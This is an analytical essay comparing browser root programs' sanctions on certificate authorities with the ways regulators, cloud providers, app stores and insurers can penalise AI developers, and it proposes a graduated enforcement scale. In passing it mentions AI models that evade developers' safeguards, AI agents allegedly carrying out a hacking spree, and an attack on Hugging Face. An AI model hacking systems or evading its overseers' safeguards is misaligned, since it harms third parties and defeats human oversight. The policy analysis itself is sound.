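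Mozilla had scheduled that cut-off because of the root's age, not as a punishment. Ben Wilson (2025), in *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA*, had discussed whether to give Chunghwa slightly longer. Many removals are of this kind. Mozilla (2026) counted 13 root removals in the spring of 2026, which Wilson (2026), in *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*, described as maintenance. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced in December that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would reject certificates that depend on an older type of CA key, whoever owns it. The number of removed roots is therefore a poor measure of how often root programs punish CAs.

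### Has the threat deterred anyone?

Distrust can protect users without deterring other CAs, because a CA that browsers no longer trust cannot endanger their users with new certificates. It deters other CAs only if they behave better than they would have without the threat, which is difficult to observe. For example, lists of incidents don't show whether a CA spent more on compliance because of what happened to Symantec.

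Early evidence suggested that penalising one certificate authority did not deter others, but that evidence is weak. In November 2015, only weeks after Google announced its penalty for Symantec's test certificates, WoSign issued two test certificates with keys for SM2, a Chinese encryption method that the Baseline Requirements did not allow. Mozilla pointed out the timing. It also doubted WoSign's explanation that Chinese law required the tests, noting that WoSign had not used the rules' procedure for conflicts with local law. The evidence is weak because Symantec's penalty at that point was only an obligation to log its certificates, and WoSign's tests broke a different rule.

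Events after the first real distrust are more telling. CrossCert, Symantec's Korean partner, kept approving test certificates until January 2017, three months after Mozilla announced its decision on WoSign. StartCom issued faulty certificates in 2017 even though it was trying to win back the browsers' trust and had strong reason to be careful.

Entrust's record is the best evidence that the threat had limited force. The six years of failures that Dickson described began around the time Chrome rejected the last of Symantec's certificates. Entrust competed with Symantec and must have known what had happened to it. But it also saw Google tolerate one unfulfilled promise after another for years. A CA's managers could reasonably have concluded that distrust was a remote danger, while revoking certificates on time would annoy customers at once.

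Ryan Hurst took a similar view of the CAs in *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, written on the day of the decision about Chunghwa and Netlock. He writes that CAs under scrutiny repeat their own and others' mistakes, settle for superficial explanations, and ask for exceptions by arguing that a fault does not affect security. He thinks Google was right to act, and he criticizes some CAs for leaving incident reports to the compliance department when engineers and managers should be involved too.

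All of this evidence comes from CAs that got into trouble. Most of the hundred or so trusted CAs have not been distrusted, and fear of distrust may well have led some of them to improve. Testing this would require measuring misissuance across all CAs over many years.

### What automated checks have done

The best long-run measurement covers only errors that software can find in the certificate itself. *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar et al., 2018) introduced ZLint, a program that compares certificates with the written rules. It found that errors had fallen drastically since 2012, and that only 0.02 per cent of the certificates issued in 2017 had any. This was mainly because a handful of large CAs consistently issued correct certificates. Many small CAs still made frequent mistakes.

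Distrust can explain little of this improvement. Much of it came before the browser makers acted against WoSign, and it was concentrated in CAs that issued huge numbers of certificates by machine. Programs like ZLint, which check certificates for errors, then became common. Since March 2025 the Baseline Requirements have obliged CAs to run such a check before they sign a certificate. The check stops many errors before anyone needs to be punished, but it cannot show whether the CA verified who owned the domain.

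For some checks, outsiders can compare the logs with other public records. Domain owners can publish a CAA record, which names the CAs that may issue certificates for the domain, and every CA must check for this record before issuing one. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) collected 4.6 million different certificates from the logs over two weeks in June 2024 and looked up the CAA records for their domains. These records may have differed from the ones the CAs saw, because owners can change them at any time and a certificate takes a while to appear in a log. Repeating this study every year would make it much easier to tell whether CAs are becoming more careful.

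The published incident figures cannot show whether distrust has worked as a sanction. In October 2025, Mozilla (2025) listed 50 incidents, of which 31 were audit findings at two CAs, PKIoverheid and SwissSign. Only two concerned late revocation of website certificates. The total also depends on how many problems CAs discover and admit, so a rise could mean worse conduct or greater honesty.

A failure in late 2025 allows a rough comparison between automatic enforcement and the threat of a penalty. In *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, Ayer (2025) found 16 CAs whose certificates had too few usable SCTs. Most had used logs that some browsers did not yet recognise, although Apple and Google publish lists of the logs to use. Browsers rejected the certificates automatically, which put nobody's security at risk but hurt the CAs' own customers. Even so,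 only five of the 16 had fixed their systems a week after Ayer's first public warning.

Ayer regretted that probably nobody would learn what had gone wrong. When a CA breaks a root program's policy, it must publish an incident report, answer questions and tell its auditor, and a bad response can lead to distrust. But logging is not part of that policy, so a CA that gets it wrong doesn't have to report it. The automatic check protected users better than a penalty could have, but it gave the CAs less reason to explain their mistakes.

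Ten months before Wayne reported its weak keys, eMudhra's brand emSign was one of the 11 CAs that had not fixed the problem. Kumar and colleagues had found that CAs with many minor errors also tended to be badly run in other ways. A single case adds little to that finding, but it supports Google's practice of looking at a CA's whole record and not only its most dangerous incident.

Automatic checks work best against deliberate evasion. If a CA backdated certificates to avoid one of Chrome's new cut-offs, as WoSign did to avoid the SHA-1 ban, it would gain nothing, even if it had little fear of punishment. A careless CA is not trying to gain anything, so root programs still depend on incident reports and the threat of distrust to deal with carelessness.

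### The certificates that Let's Encrypt did not revoke

In 2020 Let's Encrypt, the CA with the most certificates, missed a deadline set by the rules. On 29 February it discovered a bug in how it checked CAA records. When a request covered several domains that needed a fresh check, its software checked one of them several times instead of checking each one once. Let's Encrypt counted 3,048,289 affected certificates, about 2.6 per cent of those it had in use, and published a list of them, which *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites.

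The Baseline Requirements required Let's Encrypt to revoke all the affected certificates within five days. Site owners replaced more than 1.7 million in time. Shortly before the deadline on 5 March, Let's Encrypt announced that it would leave more than a million others in place to avoid breaking the sites that used them. It still revoked 445 certificates for domains whose CAA records forbade it to issue them, the ones most likely to have been misissued.

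Google had refused to accept this argument from Symantec, yet no browser maker stopped trusting Let's Encrypt. There were good reasons for the difference. Let's Encrypt reported the bug immediately, knew exactly which certificates it affected and dealt with the most suspicious ones first. Its certificates last only 90 days, so the rest were due to expire by the end of May. Symantec, by contrast, couldn't say how well its partners had checked their applicants.

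But the case also weakened the rule. If a CA may miss the deadline when too many sites would break, large CAs get an exception that small ones rarely need. Entrust made a similar argument in 2024 and was not excused, though its record was much worse. Mozilla has since tried to remove the excuse by making CAs plan for mass revocation. Mozilla (2025) gave them until 1 December 2025 to include these plans in their published statements of practice.

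Let's Encrypt now issues most domain-validated certificates, so removing it would be a larger undertaking than removing Symantec. Chrome's cut-off would help less than it did with Entrust, because most of Let's Encrypt's customers renew automatically, often on servers that nobody checks. After the cut-off, those servers would replace working certificates with ones that Chrome rejects, nearly all of them within three months. Other CAs offer free certificates through the same automatic protocol, so each site would need only a small technical change, but somebody would have to make it at hundreds of millions of sites. A root program could probably remove Let's Encrypt with a year's notice, but hardly with the few weeks that eMudhra got.

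### Article 45 and CAs with state approval

European law also limits browser makers' freedom. Article 45 of the revised eIDAS regulation, in force since May 2024, requires browsers to recognise the EU's qualified website certificates and display the site owner's identity. These certificates name a site's legal owner and come from companies that a national authority has approved. Browser makers had long given them no special treatment. Mozilla and several hundred security researchers campaigned against the draft regulation because they feared that governments could force browsers to accept a CA that the root programs considered unsafe.

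As a safeguard, Article 45a of the final text lets a browser maker take precautionary measures if it has "substantiated concerns" about a breach of security or the loss of integrity of an identified certificate or set of certificates. The browser maker must explain its concerns in writing to the European Commission, the national supervisor, the CA and the certificate's owner. The supervisor then investigates. If it decides not to withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it must ask the browser maker to end the measures.

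This would have covered eMudhra's weak keys, since the danger was obvious and the certificates were easy to identify. It fits Entrust's case poorly, because Google removed Entrust for a long pattern of bad responses and did not claim that any particular set of certificates was unsafe. The Chrome Root Program said that the conduct of Chunghwa and Netlock represented "a loss of integrity", but it meant the companies' integrity. The regulation refers to the integrity of certificates, and a supervisor could insist on that narrower meaning.

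The practical effect may be smaller than the critics feared. The regulation's preamble leaves browser makers free to choose how they secure connections and authenticate domains. They can require an ordinary certificate from a CA in their own root store for the encrypted connection, and use the qualified certificate only to display the owner's name. Distrust would then work as before for the ordinary certificate. If a court or the Commission rejected this separation, a national supervisor could make the final decision on some CAs. That would be a serious weakness, because only browser makers can act on what the logs reveal about a bad CA, as *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency systems, points out.

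Official connections have not protected CAs elsewhere. Some of the Chunghwa certificates that Chrome now rejects carry the name of Taiwan's cabinet as their issuer. eMudhra was distrusted despite its work for the Indian government, and Google acted against Netlock in 2025 even though it is based in the EU.

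## Who can penalise an AI developer today, and have they?

Google and Mozilla could read the evidence against Symantec in public logs, decide for themselves what to do and enforce the decision in their own software. No single party can do the same to an AI developer. Among regulators, the European Commission comes closest. It can demand a developer's documents, evaluate its model and order the model off the EU market. Among companies, the closest are the cloud providers that rent computers to developers, but they rarely see the safety evidence, and the largest own shares in developers they serve.

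Most alleged shortfalls have had few consequences. Google and xAI were both late with safety documents in 2025, and no authority penalised either company. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' hacking, but the case has barely begun.

### The laws in California, New York and the EU

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
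| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |
| Enforcement starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Power to withdraw a model | No express power | No express power | Yes, within the EU |

SB 53 makes a developer's own safety framework enforceable. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a large developer can be fined if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a statement that violates the law, fails to report an incident or departs from its framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, so anyone else who spots a violation has to persuade that office to act.

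California gets most of its evidence from the developers. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Members of the public can report incidents too, and the law forbids companies to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks.

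Outsiders see little of this. The bill exempts incident reports, internal risk assessments and whistleblowers' reports from California's public-records law, according to its official summary, in a copy posted by the law firm Sidley. According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents from January 2027, using only anonymised and aggregated information. Andrew Ayer found CrossCert's test certificates because anyone could search the certificate logs, but a researcher who suspected an AI developer of hiding an incident would have to rely on published documents or a leak.

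The attorney general, Rob Bonta, can also demand evidence himself. In August 2026 he announced a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, and at the end of September he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can obtain internal files that no framework requires a company to publish, but it cannot recover the tenth of the agents' activity logs that OpenAI failed to keep.

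New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but takes effect only on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Legislators cut the fines to a tenth of their original level and limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold California uses (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, but private citizens cannot (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

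New York is also setting up a specialised office in its Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that this office can make rules, and the law firm Davis Polk adds that it will enforce some provisions itself. Its power to make rules makes it a little like a root program, which can respond to a new problem by tightening its policy without waiting for legislators.

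### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. The office can request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model and can evaluate the model. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to comply, reduce the risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

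The withdrawal power is broadly worded. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask for safeguards against a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The withdrawal clause has no such test, only the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would probably still expect strong evidence, because they require regulators to act proportionately.

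Although the article uses the word "requests", Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* lists failure to carry out a requested measure among the grounds for a fine. Another ground is giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether on purpose or through negligence. A rule like that would have covered WoSign's false answers about StartCom.

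The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests a measure. If the provider then offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Lawfare compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies promise to change their behaviour and avoid a formal finding against them. Root programs negotiate similarly but cannot make promises binding. They can only threaten removal, and Entrust broke its promises for more than six years before Google carried out that threat.

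The Commission has been able to use these powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is hardly any record to judge it by. Its power over the market also ends at the EU's borders. A developer could withdraw a model from the EU and still sell it elsewhere or use it internally in the United States.

### Washington's challenge to the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court.

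In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* puts it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this preemption would last three years. It would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it might leave alone the older, more general laws that attorneys general use against companies of every kind.

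*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and want to pass an AI bill. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

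### Amodei's proposed power to block training

No American official has a power like the Commission's, though several people have proposed one. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". They cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

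On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI systems improve their successors. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, and could also block training and internal use. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure, so that they could not decide arbitrarily or in secret.

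The power over internal work goes beyond anything browser makers needed. A false certificate is dangerous only if browsers accept it, so a browser maker can protect its users by refusing it. An AI developer can cause harm before it sells anything, and the California suit against OpenAI is about models the company was still developing and testing.

Anthropic had earlier suggested blocking only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, in a confidential draft that Politico obtained in October, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The text of SB 53 in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk with the same numbers. A developer could stay below this threshold and still hide test results or ignore its own framework. Mozilla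 distrusted WoSign for deceiving it, without having to show that anyone had been or soon would be hurt.

Judging a model's risk would also be much harder than reading a timestamp. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) expects people to dispute any decision to block a model because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He supports a power to block models anyway, since the alternative is to let companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

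David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell only one family of models, while companies that make many small custom models cannot.

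Sacks has a point about tests and audits, which cost a small company proportionally more. But legislators can exempt small companies, as California and New York did with their revenue threshold, and Amodei's proposals target the most advanced models. Exemptions can leave small models unregulated, though, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, particularly ones that anybody can download and alter. The charge of capture is also weaker against the power to block models than against the tests and audits, because Anthropic's own models would be among the first that the government might block.

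A more specific danger is that the companies would choose and pay their testers, as CAs choose and pay their auditors. Amodei suggests testing by government agencies or by organisations that the government licenses. Licensing would help if the government withdrew licences for poor work, as Mozilla in effect did when it stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young Hong Kong. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee. They should notice far more than an auditor who visits once a year, but they only assess and report, so somebody else would have to stop a release.

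For now, the companies rely on voluntary promises. The leading developers agreed to police themselves in an accord they signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. VandeHei and Allen found that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Cloud providers, app stores, customers and insurers

Browser makers didn't need a statute to act against Symantec, so private companies might be able to discipline AI developers too. Cloud providers could do the most damage, because a developer that lost its rented chips could not serve its customers or continue its internal work. Providers can also act quickly. In January 2021, Amazon suspended the social network Parler over violent posts after the storming of the US Capitol, and Parler was offline for about a month.

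Parler was small, however, and depended heavily on Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic each rent computers from several companies, so losing one supplier would hurt them badly but might not stop them. Google and xAI run large data centres of their own.

A cloud provider would also struggle to know when to act. It can see how many chips a customer is using, but normally not whether the customer ran a safety test or what the result was. A large investor may learn more. Microsoft, for example, set up a joint board with OpenAI to approve new deployments, but in late 2022 it tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval.

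The largest cloud providers have serious conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and all three develop their own models. An investor would lose money by cutting off a developer, while a rival might gain, and Google is both an investor in Anthropic and a rival. Google had a conflict of interest over Symantec too, but Mozilla, which had no certificate business to protect, ran a separate investigation. None of the largest cloud providers is similarly free of conflicts.

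App stores have less power over an AI developer. Apple and Google can remove an app from most of the world's phones, but people can still open a chatbot in a browser, and businesses connect to the models directly. The stores sometimes attach conditions to a developer's return. Apple removed Parler's app in 2021 and readmitted it a few months later, after Parler changed how it moderated posts. In January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and its chatbot Grok, which people were using to make sexual images of real women and children, but both apps stayed in the stores.

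App store reviewers examine the app and what it shows to users, but they do not see how the developer tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Neither Apple nor Google is a neutral judge, since Google sells a competing chatbot and Apple has built OpenAI's and Google's models into its own products.

Large customers can ask for evidence before they sign a contract, and some negotiate a right to inspect. But when one customer leaves, the developer keeps all the others, whereas when Chrome rejects a CA, its certificates stop working for Chrome users on nearly all its customers' sites. Customers may also have priorities other than safety. The US Defense Department gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, two months after the company had missed its deadline for a safety framework. In 2026 the department excluded Anthropic because of a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's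 models.

Insurers have the best reason to look closely at a developer's records, because they pay if something goes wrong. They can demand test results before they quote a price, and they seldom compete with AI developers. But a developer that no insurer will cover can operate uninsured unless a law or contract requires insurance. In 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies, so at least some would rather avoid the risk than monitor it.

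Insurers' influence also depends on whether developers have to pay for the harm they cause. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a new law should not weaken existing liability and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm caused by carelessness. If Congress treated compliance as a complete defence, developers would have less to insure against and insurers would have less reason to inspect them.

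### Late documents at Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without the safety documentation that usually accompanies a major model. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a short model card about three weeks after the release, but outside experts complained that the card had too little detail to judge the tests.

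In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments were voluntary, so no regulator could penalise Google for breaking them. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new model. A developer that delayed as Google did would risk a fine, though it might try Google's argument that an experimental release does not count.

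xAI had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework. In February 2025 it published a draft that covered only unspecified future models, and it undertook to finish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. xAI gave no public explanation at the time. It released a new model, Grok 4, in July and published the framework on 20 August, more than three months late. It paid no official penalty either.

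Root programs require a CA that is late with an audit report to explain the delay in public. Nobody had the authority to demand such an explanation from Google or xAI for their delays.

### The complaint against OpenAI under SB 53

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 little more than a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required extra safeguards at that level, in case the model acted against OpenAI's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

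OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work independently over long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty is known to have followed the complaint.

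Symantec had also defended a narrow reading of a rule, the one on revoking certificates, but it could not simply insist on that reading because Google controlled Chrome. OpenAI alone wrote its framework and can revise it. OpenAI's interpretation stands unless the attorney general brings a case and a judge decides what the words mean.

A developer also has a reason to write its framework vaguely, since SB 53 penalises departures from it and precise commitments are easier to break.

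### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The main allegation is that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*). Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

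California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging deceptive safety claims and public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is a much older legal idea than SB 53. It covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the community, and a court that finds a nuisance can order the defendant to end it. A judge could therefore require OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which would probably affect the company more than a fine under SB 53.

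But a lawsuit is slow. Mozilla announced its final decision on WoSign less than ten weeks after GitHub complained to Google. Bonta filed the suit roughly three months after announcing his investigation, and he must now prove his allegations in court. OpenAI can challenge the evidence and appeal, which WoSign and Symantec could not do. That is fairer to the company, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's own precautions while the case continues.

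### National blocks of ChatGPT and Grok

Some governments have moved much faster by blocking a service first and negotiating afterwards. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on such data, did not check users' ages and had suffered a leak of users' conversations. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy.

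In April the authority published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use and introduce an age check. OpenAI made enough of these changes to reopen ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks, and the authority continued its investigation.

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 because of the sexual images. In mid-January, X, the social network through which most people used Grok, restricted the editing of pictures of real people. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access before the end of the month, after X and xAI promised or introduced further safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February, on the condition that X kept its promises, and warned that it would block Grok again if the violations continued.

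These blocks resemble distrust more than any fine does. Each regulator cut a company off from its users, stated what had to change and restored access after the company responded. The companies had an incentive to respond quickly because they were losing users every day. WoSign and StartCom faced much the same choice but never regained trust, partly because Mozilla asked them for much more.

The regulators' task was also easier than it would be with a hidden safety failure, because anyone could see the images Grok produced or check whether ChatGPT asked for a user's age. If a developer skipped a test for dangerous capabilities, a regulator might not find out. If it did, it would need access to the developer's records to judge whether the problem was fixed before lifting a block.

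## Which penalty would fit which shortfall?

Browser makers had many ways to penalise a certificate authority, from demanding a public explanation to removing it from their root stores. A regulator could use a version of each against an AI developer. The milder penalties would carry over fairly well. Restricting releases would work less well, because a model that people already use may itself be the danger, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

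A regulator would also have to decide separately what to do about the model, based on how dangerous it is, and what to do about the developer, based on how it behaved.

### How large a fine has to be

Economists usually analyse deterrence with a theory from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974). It assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to get more out of it than out of spending his time and money in some other way. The size of the penalty affects this choice, and so does the chance of having to pay it. For somebody who is indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so a one-in-ten chance of a $10 million fine deters as much as a certain fine of $1 million. A fine F therefore deters if

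p × F > G

where p is the probability that the offender has to pay and G is the gain from the offence.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer earns $17 billion a quarter, which was Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 according to Fortune. The developer's safety framework requires a 14-day test before each major release, but the developer skips it and releases two weeks early. Suppose this brings in extra revenue worth 5 per cent of the firm's total for those two weeks.

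- Revenue per day: $17 billion ÷ 92 = about $184.8 million
- Gain from skipping the test: 14 × $184.8 million × 0.05 = about $129 million
- Fine needed if p is 0.5: more than about $259 million

California's SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation, which this firm earns in about eight minutes. Even if it were certain to be fined, the firm would gain about $128 million by skipping the test. New York's $3 million fine for later violations hardly changes the result. A prosecutor might find several violations in one skipped test, but it would take about 259 to deter the firm.

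The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover could be too low, because the AI Act uses the turnover of the preceding financial year and AI developers can grow very quickly. At this level of revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion, which looks sufficient. If the firm's revenue had been a tenth as large in the preceding year, the maximum would be about $204 million, which is too low.

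The 5 per cent is a guess, and the necessary fine depends heavily on it. The estimate also counts revenue rather than profit. If the firm kept only a fifth of the extra revenue as profit, the gain would fall to about $26 million and the necessary fine to about $52 million. The gain would also be smaller because some customers would have bought the model two weeks later anyway, but it could be larger because a developer that beats a rival to market may keep the customers it wins for years. SB 53's maximum fine is much too small on any of these assumptions, although a developer would also have to consider lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

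Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes penalties that are tied to a developer's global annual revenue and increase with repeated violations. Such fines would reflect a developer's gains better than a fixed sum would.

Better detection can replace part of the fine. If the chance of having to pay rose from 0.5 to 0.9, a fine of about $144 million would be enough. If the chance fell to 0.1, the fine would need to be about $1.3 billion. A safety log that made skipped tests easy to spot could therefore deter as much as a large increase in the maximum fine.

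A government could save money by punishing very few offenders very severely, because catching offenders costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. But Becker notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the penalty seems excessive. He also points out that a fine only moves money from one party to another, while most other punishments hurt people besides the offender. Distrust hurt site owners, who had to replace their certificates. This is a good reason to prefer a fine wherever a fine is enough.

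### Why a single drastic penalty is a weak threat

A fine cannot stop a dangerous model from running, so a regulator needs stronger measures too. Some regulators have only one strong measure, usually the power to revoke a licence. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue in *The Benign Big Gun* that such a regulator is weaker than it looks, like a country that has nuclear weapons but no conventional forces. For example, television stations know that the public will accept taking one off the air only for an extraordinary offence, because the penalty is so drastic.

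Lamb (2016) made much the same complaint about Mozilla in *Sanctions short of distrust*, posted to Mozilla's mailing list a week after its investigation of WoSign became public. He wrote that CAs often fell far short of what people could reasonably expect, and that Mozilla kept them because distrust would hurt users, site owners and Mozilla itself. *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?*, a later essay by an engineer who had worked on a CA, reports that a CA that failed to revoke certificates on time usually had to open another incident report and faced no further consequences.

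Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a pyramid of penalties. The regulator tries persuasion first. If the firm does not respond, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, then a fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence, and finally permanent loss of the licence. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator eases off. Without this escalation, a firm can save money by resisting at first and negotiating later, because it isn't penalised for the delay.

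The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found a similar pattern in *Governing the Commons* (1990), her study of communities that share fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. In the arrangements that lasted, penalties were usually small for a first offence and rose for more serious or repeated ones. Even a small penalty reminded people that their neighbours were watching, and reassured those who kept the rules that others were keeping them too.

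The evidence for enforcement pyramids is weaker than their popularity suggests. Much of Braithwaite's evidence came from interviews and observation in places such as nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. He and Ayres concede that their data on 96 Australian agencies cannot show which agencies achieved the most. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, reports that gradual escalation has proved difficult in practice. Google had the same difficulty with Entrust, accepting one promise after another for years and then going straight to distrust.

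Starting with persuasion is also dangerous if the first offence could be catastrophic. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail when a firm cares only about profit and deals with the regulator only once. AI developers will deal with their regulators many times, but a single release could do harm that no later penalty can undo. So a regulator must be able to skip persuasion and start halfway up the enforcement pyramid.

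### Seven steps from the certificate cases

The table lists the browser makers' penalties from mildest to most severe. The AI versions are suggestions, and no regulator has adopted the scale.

| Step | Example from the CA cases | Version for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public post-mortem with a deadline | Google asked Symantec to explain why it had missed certificates | A public account of the shortfall within, say, two weeks |
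| Fuller logging | Google made Symantec log all new certificates | Entries on internal models and on tests the framework does not require |
| Audit by an approved auditor | Mozilla had to approve WoSign's auditors | An evaluator whom the regulator selects and the developer pays |
| Loss of a privileged status | Google proposed to stop displaying Symantec's EV certificates as EV | No new public contracts |
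| No new releases | Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust | Existing models stay in use, but the developer cannot release others |
| Operation by an outside party | Google required other CAs to issue certificates to Symantec's customers | An outside body decides on releases and checks the safeguards |
| Full exclusion with conditions for return | WoSign had to pass audits and apply with new roots | Withdrawal of all models until the developer meets published conditions |

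A post-mortem takes little work and gives outsiders something to check, but the regulator must be able to reject a bad one, as Google did with Entrust's. For a serious shortfall, someone other than the developer should write the post-mortem. Ayres and Braithwaite describe how the US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded companies, including Gulf Oil, to pay independent lawyers for public reports on the companies' misconduct. This saved the regulator much of the cost of investigating.

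**Fuller logging.** Lamb's first suggestion was to require SCTs from CAs with a bad record. Sleevi objected in the same discussion that nobody should regard CT as a punishment, because every CA ought to log its certificates. Likewise, if only offending AI developers had to keep a safety log, an entry would look like an admission of guilt. Every developer should therefore log the basics, and the penalty should be having to log more detail. The logging that Google imposed on Symantec showed that the extra detail is useful.

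**An approved audit.** Lamb also proposed that browser makers choose the auditors and that CAs pay for them. He modeled this on an agreement between European states to inspect ships in their ports, regardless of the ships' flags or what their home countries have certified. Markham asked how the auditors would stay independent if the CAs paid them, and how they would protect the CAs' secrets. Lamb answered that a separate body could pool fees from all CAs so that no auditor depended on a single client, and that auditors were used to handling secrets.

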